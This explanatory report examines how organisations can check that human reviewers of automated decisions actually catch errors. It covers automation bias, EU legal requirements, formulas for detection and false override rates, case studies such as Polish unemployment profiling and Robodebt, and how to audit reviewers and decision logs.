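# Auditing, sampling and feedback from affected people as checks on human oversight of AI decisions

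## What human oversight of AI decisions is and why it has to be checked

Human oversight of AI decisions means that people monitor an automated system, judge its outputs and step in when an output is wrong or unfair. Benefit offices, banks, employers and hospitals rely on it when software helps make decisions about individuals, and European law requires it for many such uses. Having people in this role does not guarantee that they catch the software's mistakes. Organisations can check whether they do in three main ways: auditing the whole arrangement, re-examining a sample of past decisions, and listening to the people affected.

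In an invented but ordinary case, a man loses his job and applies for income support. A computer system compares his form with tax records, finds more income on file than he declared, and recommends refusal. An official reads the recommendation, spends four minutes on the file, and confirms the refusal. The man receives a refusal letter. In fact, his former employer had reported his last wages under the wrong month, and he was entitled to the money.

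This is automated decision-making, the use of a computer system, with or without AI, to make or largely determine decisions about people. The official is the reviewer, who looks at the system's output in a case and can accept or change it, and the man is the affected person. The office keeps a decision log, which records each case's inputs, the system's output, the reviewer's action, the reasons and the time taken. In this case, the log shows that the system recommended refusal and the reviewer agreed. Nothing in it looks wrong, because a correct refusal would leave the same kind of entry.

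Lawmakers want a person to oversee AI decisions for several reasons. In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find three in the literature: a human may correct the system's errors and biases; can answer for the result, as software cannot; and can take account of someone's circumstances. All three assume that the person does more than confirm the system's output.

### Review before a decision and examination after it

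The official acts before the refusal takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, concentrates on this stage in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) because it is the last point at which anyone can prevent the harm. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when it improves the decisions and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm, so a signature on a file alone does not meet either definition.

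A checker, usually someone other than the reviewer, re-examines a past decision to see whether the system and the reviewer got it right. This comes too late to spare the man his weeks without income, but the checker can take longer over the file, use facts that have since emerged and compare many cases. A checker who compares forty wrong refusals may notice that they all involve the same employer's payroll software, while a reviewer who sees only one may take it for a fluke.

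### Why a reviewer's presence proves little

The best-known obstacle to human oversight is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment from the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with more experience.

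Good systems can make this worse. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational for the person watching it to attend to something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, inattention becomes a habit, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". The order of events also matters, because a judge who sees a high risk score before weighing the case tends to notice the facts that fit the score. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem, which is that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

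The evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI's output reduces over-reliance on it. The EDPS describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Wrong recommendations that came with short, easily read explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whom the EDPS also cites, found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, particularly when the task is hard and the explanation is simple.

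Human reviewers may not have enough time to check decisions properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax-office income data with the income welfare recipients had reported, and often sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

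Reviewers may also lack information, or the authority to act on it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category throughout this period, but they had heavy caseloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The way the system presented its results also made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

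Even reviewers with time and authority may not use them in the affected person's favour. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some participants received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that feature, and some received none. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

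Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught errors, but also cases in which people trusted themselves too much and overrode correct outputs. These situations are hard to tell apart from outside. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers could produce that figure by carefully reviewing the recommendations of a very accurate system, or by accepting them without checking.

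### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they derive four conditions from it. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, they can carry out that action, they know about both the risk and the action, and they want to avert the risk. The EDPS adopted these conditions in its 2025 paper with some changes of wording.

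| Sterz and colleagues | EDPS | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference | Means to intervene and override | The official can change "refuse" to "pay", and the change takes effect |
| Epistemic access: sufficient knowledge of the situation | Access to the relevant information | The official can see which income figures clash and where each came from |
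| Self-control: the person can choose any available course and follow it through | Agency | The official is alert, and free to disagree with the system |
| Fitting intentions: aims that suit the role | Fitting intentions | The official cares more about a right decision than a short queue |

The two conditions in the third row differ. Sterz and colleagues illustrate a lack of self-control mainly with the reviewer's own state, such as exhaustion, intoxication or an inability to concentrate on a very dull job. The EDPS uses "agency" to mean the ability to override when appropriate, and it stresses that employees must not fear consequences for doing so. The EDPS version is probably more useful for a benefit office, because a manager can act to reduce fear of reprisal, and even an alert official may be afraid to override.

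Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Blaming an official for the refusal therefore misplaces responsibility if the official had no usable override or could not see the conflicting records. The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats in this way and wants failures to prompt an inquiry into the whole arrangement.

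The conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. They list sixteen factors that make the conditions easier or harder to meet, from training and job design to exhaustion. Accountability is the only factor they mark as able to both help and hinder the same condition. A reviewer who expects to justify decisions may read more carefully, but if only overrides require a written report, the same reviewer may let a wrong output stand to avoid writing one.

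An organisation can easily document that it has an override button, a training course and a job description, but the second condition requires the official to have understood the conflict between two income figures on a busy afternoon, which is much harder to document.

### What European law requires

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that this works as a general ban, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases authorised by EU or national law. By default, then, a human must be involved before such a decision is made. Where an exception applies, the affected person can still obtain human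 intervention afterwards, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under EU guidelines from 2017, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers information besides the system's output. An office with a nominal reviewer may still treat its decisions as human ones, place them outside Article 22 and tell applicants nothing about the system. Levitina notes that such a breach is then practically impossible to detect. The man in the example would not know that he had anything to contest. Levitina also observes that the GDPR sets no quality standard for the human's part in the decision.

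The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In *The Digital Omnibus*, an account from spring 2026, the campaign group EDRi said the changes would weaken the safeguard and reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped them.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores credit. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview also lists the broader category of software that controls access to certain essential private and public services. Article 14, in the Commission's consolidated text, requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Providers must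 also enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 of the same text requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much by itself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a warning in the manual does not reduce a reviewer's target of eighty files a day. Article 14 also does not specify how many wrong outputs reviewers have to catch.

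None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 regulation (EUR-Lex), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit and public benefits. For AI in regulated products under Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefit office that keeps its present system unchanged could therefore have until August 2030. The dates were moved partly because the standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, is finished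 and the rest are still in development.

### Three checks on the reviewers

The EDPS published its paper in September 2025 and followed it in May 2026 with a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. EU institutions can use the checklist to assess themselves, but it is not a formal test of compliance. Both documents present auditing, sampling and feedback from affected people as ways of checking that human oversight works, alongside other measures such as a second reviewer for important decisions.

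An audit examines the AI system, its reviewers and the organisation together. The EDPS wants regular external audits to check how much reviewers rely on the system, whether they see its output before or after forming their own view, whether the interface gives them enough time and information, and whether the workplace encourages them to disagree. In the benefit office, an auditor could find that the word "refuse" fills the top of the screen while the two income figures are three clicks away. The checklist adds internal audits of the decision logs.

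Sampling is used to examine past decisions. The 2025 paper describes it largely as a substitute for review, in which people inspect a representative subset because there are too many decisions to see each one. In the checklist, sampling is a check on the logs, with a defined rate, such as 10% of the total, and a mix of outcomes, such as approvals and refusals. Only the second use can show how well reviewers perform, because in the first there may be no reviewer for the individual case. With a random 10% sample, the decision to refuse the man has a one in ten chance of being checked, and by then it has already taken effect.

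Feedback shows how decisions affect people. It reaches the organisation through complaints, appeals, surveys and anonymous reports, and can include facts missing from the logs. For example, the man knows which month he last earned wages. But he can report this only if he understands why the office refused him and can find a way to object, so the checklist asks for appeal routes that people can actually use.

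The checklist suggests tracking reviewers' performance with indicators such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and reporting regularly to management. It gives no formula for either indicator.

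## Measuring whether reviewers catch the system's errors

The override rate, one of the two indicators in the EDPS checklist, is the share of reviewed system outputs that reviewers changed. An office can calculate it directly from its decision log. It measures how often reviewers disagree with the system, but not whether they disagree in the right cases.

### What the override rate leaves out

To find out whether reviewers help, an office needs three other rates. The system error rate, p, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, h, is the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers change. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that reviewers change. Psychologists usually call h the "hit" rate and f the "false alarm" rate.

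In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a benefit, changing a wrong output makes it right and changing a right output makes it wrong. After review, then, the wrong decisions are of two kinds. Reviewers miss a share 1−h of the system's errors, which leaves p(1−h) of all decisions wrong. They also spoil a share f of the right outputs, which adds (1−p)f. Together these give:

final error rate = p(1−h) + (1−p)f

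Without review the error rate would simply be p. Review therefore reduces errors only if reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil:

p·h > (1−p)·f

Suppose two teams each review 10,000 decisions, of which the system got 500 wrong, so that p is 5%. Each team overrides 400 outputs.

| | Team A | Team B | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 350 | 20 | 0 |
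| Wrong outputs missed | 150 | 480 | 500 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 50 | 380 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions left | 200 | 860 | 500 |
| Detection rate, h | 70% | 4% | – |
| False override rate, f | 0.5% | 4% | – |

Both teams have an override rate of 4%, so a manager who saw only that figure could not tell them apart. Team A cut the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 200. Team B changed 4% of the wrong outputs and 4% of the right ones, the same result as overriding 400 files at random. This left 860 wrong decisions, 360 more than with no review.

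The condition for review to help is met exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. An office can test this by re-examining only the overrides, which here means 400 files instead of 10,000. This would show that Team A removed a net 300 errors and Team B added a net 360, but it would not reveal the 150 errors that Team A missed, because reviewers confirmed those outputs. To estimate h, the office also has to re-examine a sample of confirmed outputs, or plant known errors among the real work and count how many the reviewers catch.

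The condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves. When p is 5%, h must be more than 19 times as large as f, and when p is 1%, more than 99 times as large. With the old system, Team A reduced the number of wrong decisions by 300. Suppose the office buys a better system that makes only 50 errors in 10,000 decisions, and the team works exactly as before. The team now misses 15 of the 50 errors and spoils about 52 right outputs. That leaves about 67 wrong decisions, about 17 more than the system would have made alone.

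An experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) found that adding a human increased the uptake of automated decision-making but made the decisions less accurate. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, cites a laboratory experiment in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. He concludes that organisations should use human monitors only where they have proved that the monitors prevent harm in that particular case.

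The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but few offices would. A wrongful refusal can leave someone without money for rent, while the office may be able to recover a wrongful payment. If an office considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful payment, it can count each wrongful refusal five times. Reviewing recommended refusals is then worthwhile when 5·p·h exceeds (1−p)·f. If p is 5%, the detection rate has to be only about four times the false override rate. This calculation requires separate values of p, h and f for refusals and approvals, which are also useful because reviewers may check one kind of case more carefully than the other.

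When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, reviewers can replace one wrong output with another, so the formula gives only the lowest error rate the review could have produced.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for intervening

Reviewers can have a low detection rate because they cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones, or because they can tell but seldom act on their doubts. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Researchers developed it in the 1950s, partly to study how radar operators pick out aircraft from noise.

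In the theory, every case leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong outputs look perfectly ordinary and some right ones look odd. The reviewer intervenes when suspicion passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and the standard measure of it is:

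d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. Team A's sensitivity is about 3.1, and Team B's is zero because its h and f are equal.

The threshold for overriding matters as much as the sensitivity. Suppose a third team, with a sensitivity of 2, reviews the same 10,000 decisions with 500 errors. If its members override on mild suspicion and change 5% of the right outputs, they catch about 64% of the errors but leave about 656 wrong decisions, more than the system's original 500. If they wait for stronger grounds and change only 0.5% of the right outputs, they catch about 28% of the errors and leave about 407 wrong decisions. Because a higher detection rate can accompany more wrong decisions, an office should not report h without f.

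The distinction also helps a manager choose a remedy. Telling reviewers to override more often, or setting them a target for overrides, changes only their threshold. Better information, more time and training can raise their sensitivity. The theory assumes that reviewers look at the case, so the idea of a threshold does not usefully apply to someone who confirms every file without reading it.

### Reading a low override rate: unemployment profiling in Poland

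The Polish job centres described earlier show how an organisation can unintentionally raise the threshold. Their profiling algorithm scored each unemployed person on 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest after an interview. About a third of people fell into the lowest of the three categories, the third profile. This shut them out of most support programmes, and they had no right to appeal.

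Counsellors had to type a justification to change a profile, but not to confirm it. The ministry could inspect these justifications, and the software displayed a warning that it registered all changes. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. This suggests that the low rate had more to do with reluctance than with a missing or hidden override. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's decision to scrap the system, attributes the low rate more to lack of time than to fear of supervisors.

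Reviewers cannot have corrected more errors than they made overrides, so h can be no higher than the override rate divided by p. Nobody knows the Polish algorithm's error rate, partly because there was no agreed standard for the right profile. But if one profile in twenty was wrong, counsellors corrected at most 12% of the wrong ones. They could have corrected 80% only if the algorithm was wrong in no more than about 0.7% of cases.

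It is hard to believe that the Polish job centres' system was so accurate. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and the 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although counsellors repeatedly heard about both. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in an official evaluation 80% of local job centres wanted it changed. In Spain, police officers did not follow 5% of VioGén's recommendations, and that figure also limits how many of the system's errors they can have caught. With a separate estimate of the system's error rate, an auditor could work out what share of the errors the officers caught at most.

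The Polish override rate may also understate how much staff intervened, because counsellors had considerable influence over the answers entered into the algorithm. One told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she entered "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Their later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), describes staff who were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it.

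In the log, a case like this looks like agreement between the counsellor and the algorithm. An office that wants to find such cases has to log changes to the inputs as well as the output, especially answers that staff re-enter after seeing a score. Workarounds do not necessarily improve on the algorithm. Pushing a homeless person into the third profile, for example, denied that person most of the available support.

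### Review time and agreement between reviewers

The time a reviewer spends on a case is also easy to log, and very short times are the most informative. The EDPS points out that the time needed depends on the task, since confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. An office can set its own minimum by timing experienced staff as they open and read the documents required for a type of case. If they need at least three minutes, a reviewer who confirms a refusal after forty seconds has not read the documents. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did read them, since a file may stay open while the reviewer is away.

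In Poland, the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds a question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. These figures cover the interview, not the review of the resulting profile, but a counsellor who has spent 15 seconds on each answer has little information with which to question the algorithm's result.

Average review times can mislead, because good reviewers may divide their time unevenly. A team that spends ten seconds on plain cases and five minutes on doubtful ones may catch more errors than a team that spends one minute on every case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found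 this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with methods such as focusing on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously. The study was small and recorded what participants thought of their methods, not how many errors they caught. Still, it is a reason to look at the spread of review times as well as the average.

An office can also give the same cases to two reviewers who work separately. When they disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one of them must be wrong, so the office learns something about their errors before anyone has established the right answers.

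The plain percentage of agreement is nearly useless when overrides are rare. Suppose two reviewers each override 40 outputs in the same 1,000 cases, but only five of those outputs are the same. They agree in 930 cases, or 93%. Two people who each overrode 4% of outputs at random would agree in about 92.3%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

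These two reviewers have a kappa of about 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagree in 70 cases, so between them they made at least 70 wrong decisions.

If two reviewers both defer to the system, they will agree almost perfectly and miss the same errors, so high agreement does not prove that they are accurate. It helps to have at least one of them decide without seeing the system's output.

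### Comparing decisions with and without the system's advice

An office can get a baseline of decisions made without the system's advice by hiding the output in a random selection of cases, or by asking reviewers to record a provisional decision before they see it. It can then compare the system alone, reviewers alone, and reviewers using the system.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre made this comparison in the experiment on hiring and lending mentioned earlier, reported in full in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first recruited about 500 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 experimental units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew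 how every applicant had performed, which an employer or a bank rarely knows about the people it turns down.

They then used these results to train two kinds of decision tool. The "generic" tool took account of gender and nationality, and the "fair" one left them out. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that 477 professionals used the generic tool, 474 used the fair one and 460 had no tool. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and the researchers paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The table gives the chosen applicants' average result, measured in units repaid for lending and sums completed for hiring.

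| Task and tool | Professionals without a tool | Professionals with the tool | The tool's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without a tool, the professionals did no better than chance. Having one did not improve their choices, and they would have earned more by always following it. They followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. They overrode the tool far more often than the Polish counsellors, who almost never overrode theirs, but this did not improve their choices. The researchers did not test the tools on a separate group of applicants and acknowledge that they may have overestimated how well the tools would work on new people, so the tools' advantage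 could well be smaller elsewhere.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias. By contrast, HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices in a University of Washington experiment mirrored the AI's bias. They chose three of five candidates for interview in each of four rounds, the first without AI advice and the others with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Given these differing results, an office should not assume that its reviewers rely too much or too little on a system without measuring it.

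The designs also differ in their baselines. In Washington, each participant's first round served as their baseline, which mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of practice. The Joint Research Centre avoided this by using a separate baseline group, but that requires more participants.

Asking reviewers how much they rely on the system cannot replace either design. Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants this and found no significant relation between their answers and how often they followed the recommendations. Participants also rated the two tools as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using.

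### Measuring fairness by group

Interpreting the results on discrimination requires the baseline, in which the professionals decided without a tool. They tended to prefer women to otherwise similar men, and German professionals preferred German applicants. The generic tool gave better grades to men and to Germans. People who used it chose Italians less often, and the change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding alone. The fair tool removed the gender bias but did not reduce the German professionals' bias against Italians, even though it ignored nationality.

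The published accounts differ on how the generic tool affected gender bias. The conference paper reports that it turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. The detailed results in the 2025 report indicate that it reduced bias against men overall and reversed it among male professionals. If the 2025 report is right, a discriminatory tool made the overall figures look more balanced by countering a bias that people already had. An office that checked only the final share of women hired could mistake this for fairness.

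For each group, an office should therefore compare what reviewers decide without advice, what the system recommends and what reviewers decide after seeing the recommendation. Neither testing the software for bias nor checking the final totals is enough. The office should also break down the results by reviewer, since in this experiment the effect depended on who was deciding. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest examining the overrides for bias, because their participants overrode the fair tool partly to suit their own preferences.

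These comparisons detect unequal treatment of similar people. If an office has also established which decisions were right, it can calculate p, h and f for each group. Suppose 1,000 of Team A's 10,000 cases concern foreign nationals, and 100 of the system's 500 errors are in those cases. Team A catches 320 of the 400 errors affecting citizens but only 30 of the 100 affecting foreign nationals, so its overall detection rate is still 70%. Of its 50 false overrides, 45 concern citizens and five concern foreign nationals. Review then lowers the error rate from 4.4% to 1.4% for citizens and from 10% to 7.5% for foreign nationals. Foreign nationals were a little over twice as likely as citizens to get a wrong decision before review, and are more than five times as likely after it.

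## Auditing the system and the people who oversee it

Detection and override rates show how well reviewers perform, but not why. If officials catch only 4% of wrong refusals, they may lack time, information, training or permission to disagree, and each cause needs a different remedy. An auditor tries to find out which cause applies.

An audit has seven steps: setting the scope, choosing the auditor, agreeing on access, gathering evidence, writing up the findings, publishing them and fixing a date for the next audit. The early steps limit what the later ones can reveal, so an audit can fail before the auditor gathers any evidence.

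### Setting the scope

An audit's scope lists the decisions, systems and people that the auditor will examine. Some organisations cannot yet draw up that list. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) studied how Dutch public bodies use software that picks out people or files for closer checking. Of the 50 bodies that answered, 22% used such tools, 68% did not and 10% did not know. Many of the bodies the researchers interviewed were still working out which tools they had, so an audit may have to begin with an inventory.

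An audit should also cover more than the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer watches results across many patients and retrains the system if its accuracy drifts. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces rules and contracts, for instance by using patients' reports to demand retraining. If officials in the benefit office corrected the same payroll error every week but nobody told the developer, an audit limited to the officials would find them doing well while the system kept making the error.

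Gaube and colleagues also describe three levels of ambition for oversight, and each needs its own evidence. If a person only has to take over when the system fails, the auditor can test the handover. If the person has to detect errors, the auditor needs the detection rate and the false override rate. If the organisation claims that people and the system do better together than either does alone, the auditor needs to know how well each performs alone. That claim would have failed in the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, where professionals using the tool did worse than the tool alone.

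An audit can easily leave out decisions that no reviewer sees. Suppose an employer's software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. An audit of the recruiter's decisions would cover those 20 applicants but miss the other 380, whom the employer rejected without anyone reading their applications.

### Choosing the auditor

Auditors differ in how independent they are and in how much they can see, and the two rarely go together.

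| Auditor | Independence | Access | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Low, because it answers to the same management | Usually full | Reluctance to embarrass colleagues |
| Hired outside firm | Moderate, because the client pays and can hire someone else next time | Whatever the contract allows | The client chooses the questions |
| Regulator | High | Legal powers to demand information | Too few staff to audit many organisations |
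| Uninvited outsider, such as a journalist, researcher or campaign group | High | Public records, donated data, interviews with affected people | Has to infer how the system works |

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) points out that data protection authorities may lack the resources for such audits and typically choose other kinds of investigation. This may limit regulators, even though they look like the strongest auditors in theory. The 2026 recruitment inquiry by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covered about 30 employers, a tiny share of those that recruit in Britain. Most organisations will therefore only face audits that they do themselves or pay for.

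Outside experts add little if they cannot speak freely or change anything. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS recounts that the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. An outside auditor should therefore make sure, before starting work, that it may publish its findings and that a named manager must reply to them.

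The legal scholar Johann Laux has proposed "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that the people in it may be biased, mistaken or self-interested. Two of the six principles that the EDPS lists from his 2023 article directly concern the choice of auditor. One is "periodic mandates", meaning that auditors and review panels serve limited terms or rotate so that they do not grow too close to the organisation. The other is "collective decision-making", meaning that several people or bodies judge together, which reduces the influence of any one person's bias.

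When auditors rotate, each new one needs time to learn how the office works. An organisation could keep some of that knowledge by replacing only part of a panel at a time. The EDPS acknowledges that collective judgement does not guarantee competence. Whether it helps depends partly on how accurate each auditor is. If three auditors judge independently whether a reviewer really examined a file, and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right in about 90% of cases. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right in about 35%. The gain also disappears if the auditors share the same blind spot or defer to the most senior among them, so they should record their judgements separately before discussing them.

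Neither principle, the EDPS warns, protects against an organisation whose unwritten norms are themselves biased.

### Getting enough data

The audited organisation usually decides what data an outside auditor receives. Zaccour and colleagues simulated how this could affect an audit's conclusions. They trained one model to predict reoffending among about 25,800 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and another to predict which of about 221,700 people on low incomes in New York State had public health insurance. They measured the gap between racial groups in each model's outputs using records they had set aside. Then they degraded the data in various ways and checked whether an auditor would reach the same conclusion.

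| What the auditor receives | A real audit of this kind | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of right and wrong outputs for each group | The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights on the childcare allowance fraud algorithm, 2021 | Generally accurate, even with random noise added to protect privacy |
| Individual records with the model's outputs | The news organisation ProPublica on COMPAS, a US reoffending score, 2016 | Accurate with large samples, unreliable below about 1,000 records |
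| Individual records without outputs, so that the auditor has to rebuild the model | The campaign group La Quadrature du Net on the French family allowance fund, 2023 (a comparable case) | Needed much more data, because part of it went into rebuilding the model |

Small samples could reverse the result. In the parole case, the true gap was seven percentage points to the disadvantage of Black people. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 records, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a gap in the other direction. Missing information could also lead to a wrong answer if the auditor had to run the model on records that lacked one important variable, though removing minor variables did little harm.

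So a good table of counts can be more useful than a small or stripped-down set of individual records. This is encouraging for auditors, because organisations often give privacy as a reason for withholding records. But Zaccour and colleagues deliberately chose one of the simplest audit tasks, measuring group differences in a model's yes-or-no outputs when the right answers are known. An auditor cannot tell from such a table why a gap exists, and the table contains no information about reviewers.

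To audit reviewers in the same way, an auditor can ask for four counts per group: wrong outputs changed, wrong outputs confirmed, right outputs changed and right outputs confirmed. The auditor can use these to calculate the system error rate, the detection rate and the false override rate. Some of the counts will be small. If Team A, which overrode 400 of 10,000 outputs, handed over a random sample of 1,000 cases, the auditor would find about 40 overrides, only three or four of them in cases about foreign nationals.

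Privacy noise also matters more for small counts. With 1,000 records, Zaccour and colleagues got reliable results from the tables only if the noise was mild, shifting each count by about two on average. A shift of two hardly affects a count of 400, but it could turn Team A's five false overrides among foreign nationals into three or seven. For these reasons, an auditor of human oversight should ask for counts from the whole log.

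### What the decision log must hold

An auditor can study only what the office recorded at the time. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, recommends logging every override with its reasons, as well as the actions reviewers took and what they considered in reaching the final decision. A log that supports the measures an auditor needs would hold at least the following.

| Entry | What an auditor can do with it |
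|---|---|
| The inputs, their sources and any later changes to them | Find reviewers who alter the answers to get a different output |
| The system's version, output and confidence score | Separate results before and after an update |
| When the reviewer first saw the output, and any provisional decision made before that | Measure how far the output moved the reviewer |
| A code for each reviewer, and the number of cases they handled that day | Compare reviewers, and compare light days with heavy ones |
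| Which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long | Find confirmations made without reading the file |
| The reviewer's action and reasons | Judge whether the reasons refer to facts in the case |
| The final decision, and any change by a manager | Find overrides that a manager reversed |
| Later corrections, complaints and appeals | Identify decisions that turned out to be wrong |

If reviewers must give a reason only when they override the system, confirming its output becomes the easier choice. To avoid this, an office can ask for a short reason in both cases, or ask for one in a random selection of confirmations. An auditor learns little from a reason that could apply to anyone, such as "agree with assessment", but can see from "the employer confirmed the March wages by phone" that the reviewer did more than read the output.

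The office also has to keep the log long enough to cover the period being audited. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, deployers will have to keep the logs those systems generate for at least six months. If an office deletes entries after six months, an annual audit will miss half the year.

Detailed logging is also surveillance of employees, so the office should tell reviewers what it records. It should also avoid making any one measure a performance target, because reviewers who know that the software records how long each document is open may leave files open to look thorough.

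### What logs miss

Even a complete log does not show whether a manager told staff in a meeting to stop overriding the system, or whether a reviewer understood a document that was open on the screen. An auditor has to learn these things in other ways.

Interviews are a good way to find out about pressure on reviewers and the workarounds they use. Reviewers are poor judges of how much they rely on a system, so an auditor can instead ask about the last time they disagreed with an output, what they did next and how their manager reacted. The auditor should interview reviewers without their managers present and also speak to some former reviewers.

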